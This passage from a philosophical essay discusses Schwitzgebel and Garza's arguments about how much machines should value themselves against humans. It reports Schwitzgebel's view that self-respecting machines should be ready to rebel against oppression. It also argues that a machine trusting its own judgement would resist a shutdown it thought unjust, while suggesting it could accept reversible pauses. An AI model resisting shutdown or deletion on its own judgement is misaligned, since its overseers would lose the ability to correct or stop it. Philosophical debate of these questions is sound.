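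One of his arguments is that it would be odd to respect every person except oneself. It would be odd, for example, to see a train full of passengers in a mirror, think that all of them deserve respect, and then change your mind about one because you recognise yourself. This is a good argument against setting *s* far below *m*. The AI soldiers that he and Garza imagined in 2020 would throw themselves in front of a truck that had a 5% chance of killing a human comrade. If doing so meant certain destruction, they would be valuing their own lives at no more than a twentieth of a human's. But the mirror example supports equal regard, so it gives no reason to set *s* above *m*.

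But Schwitzgebel goes further and holds that self-respecting machines should be ready to rebel if people oppress them badly enough. Equal regard alone doesn't rule out rebellion. A machine with *s* = *m* that trusted its own judgement would resist any shutdown it thought unjust, just as a car with *w* = 1 may ignore an operator it thinks is mistaken.

Self-respect doesn't always require resistance, though. People who value themselves properly still submit to quarantine or arrest and contest the decision afterwards, so a machine could accept a reversible pause and contest it later. This reply is much weaker for permanent deletion, or for a machine whose owners never let it contest anything. Schwitzgebel and Garza accept that machines free to reject human values might be dangerous. They also accept that it may be wise never to build machines that deserve such freedom, which is close to Bryson's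 conclusion.
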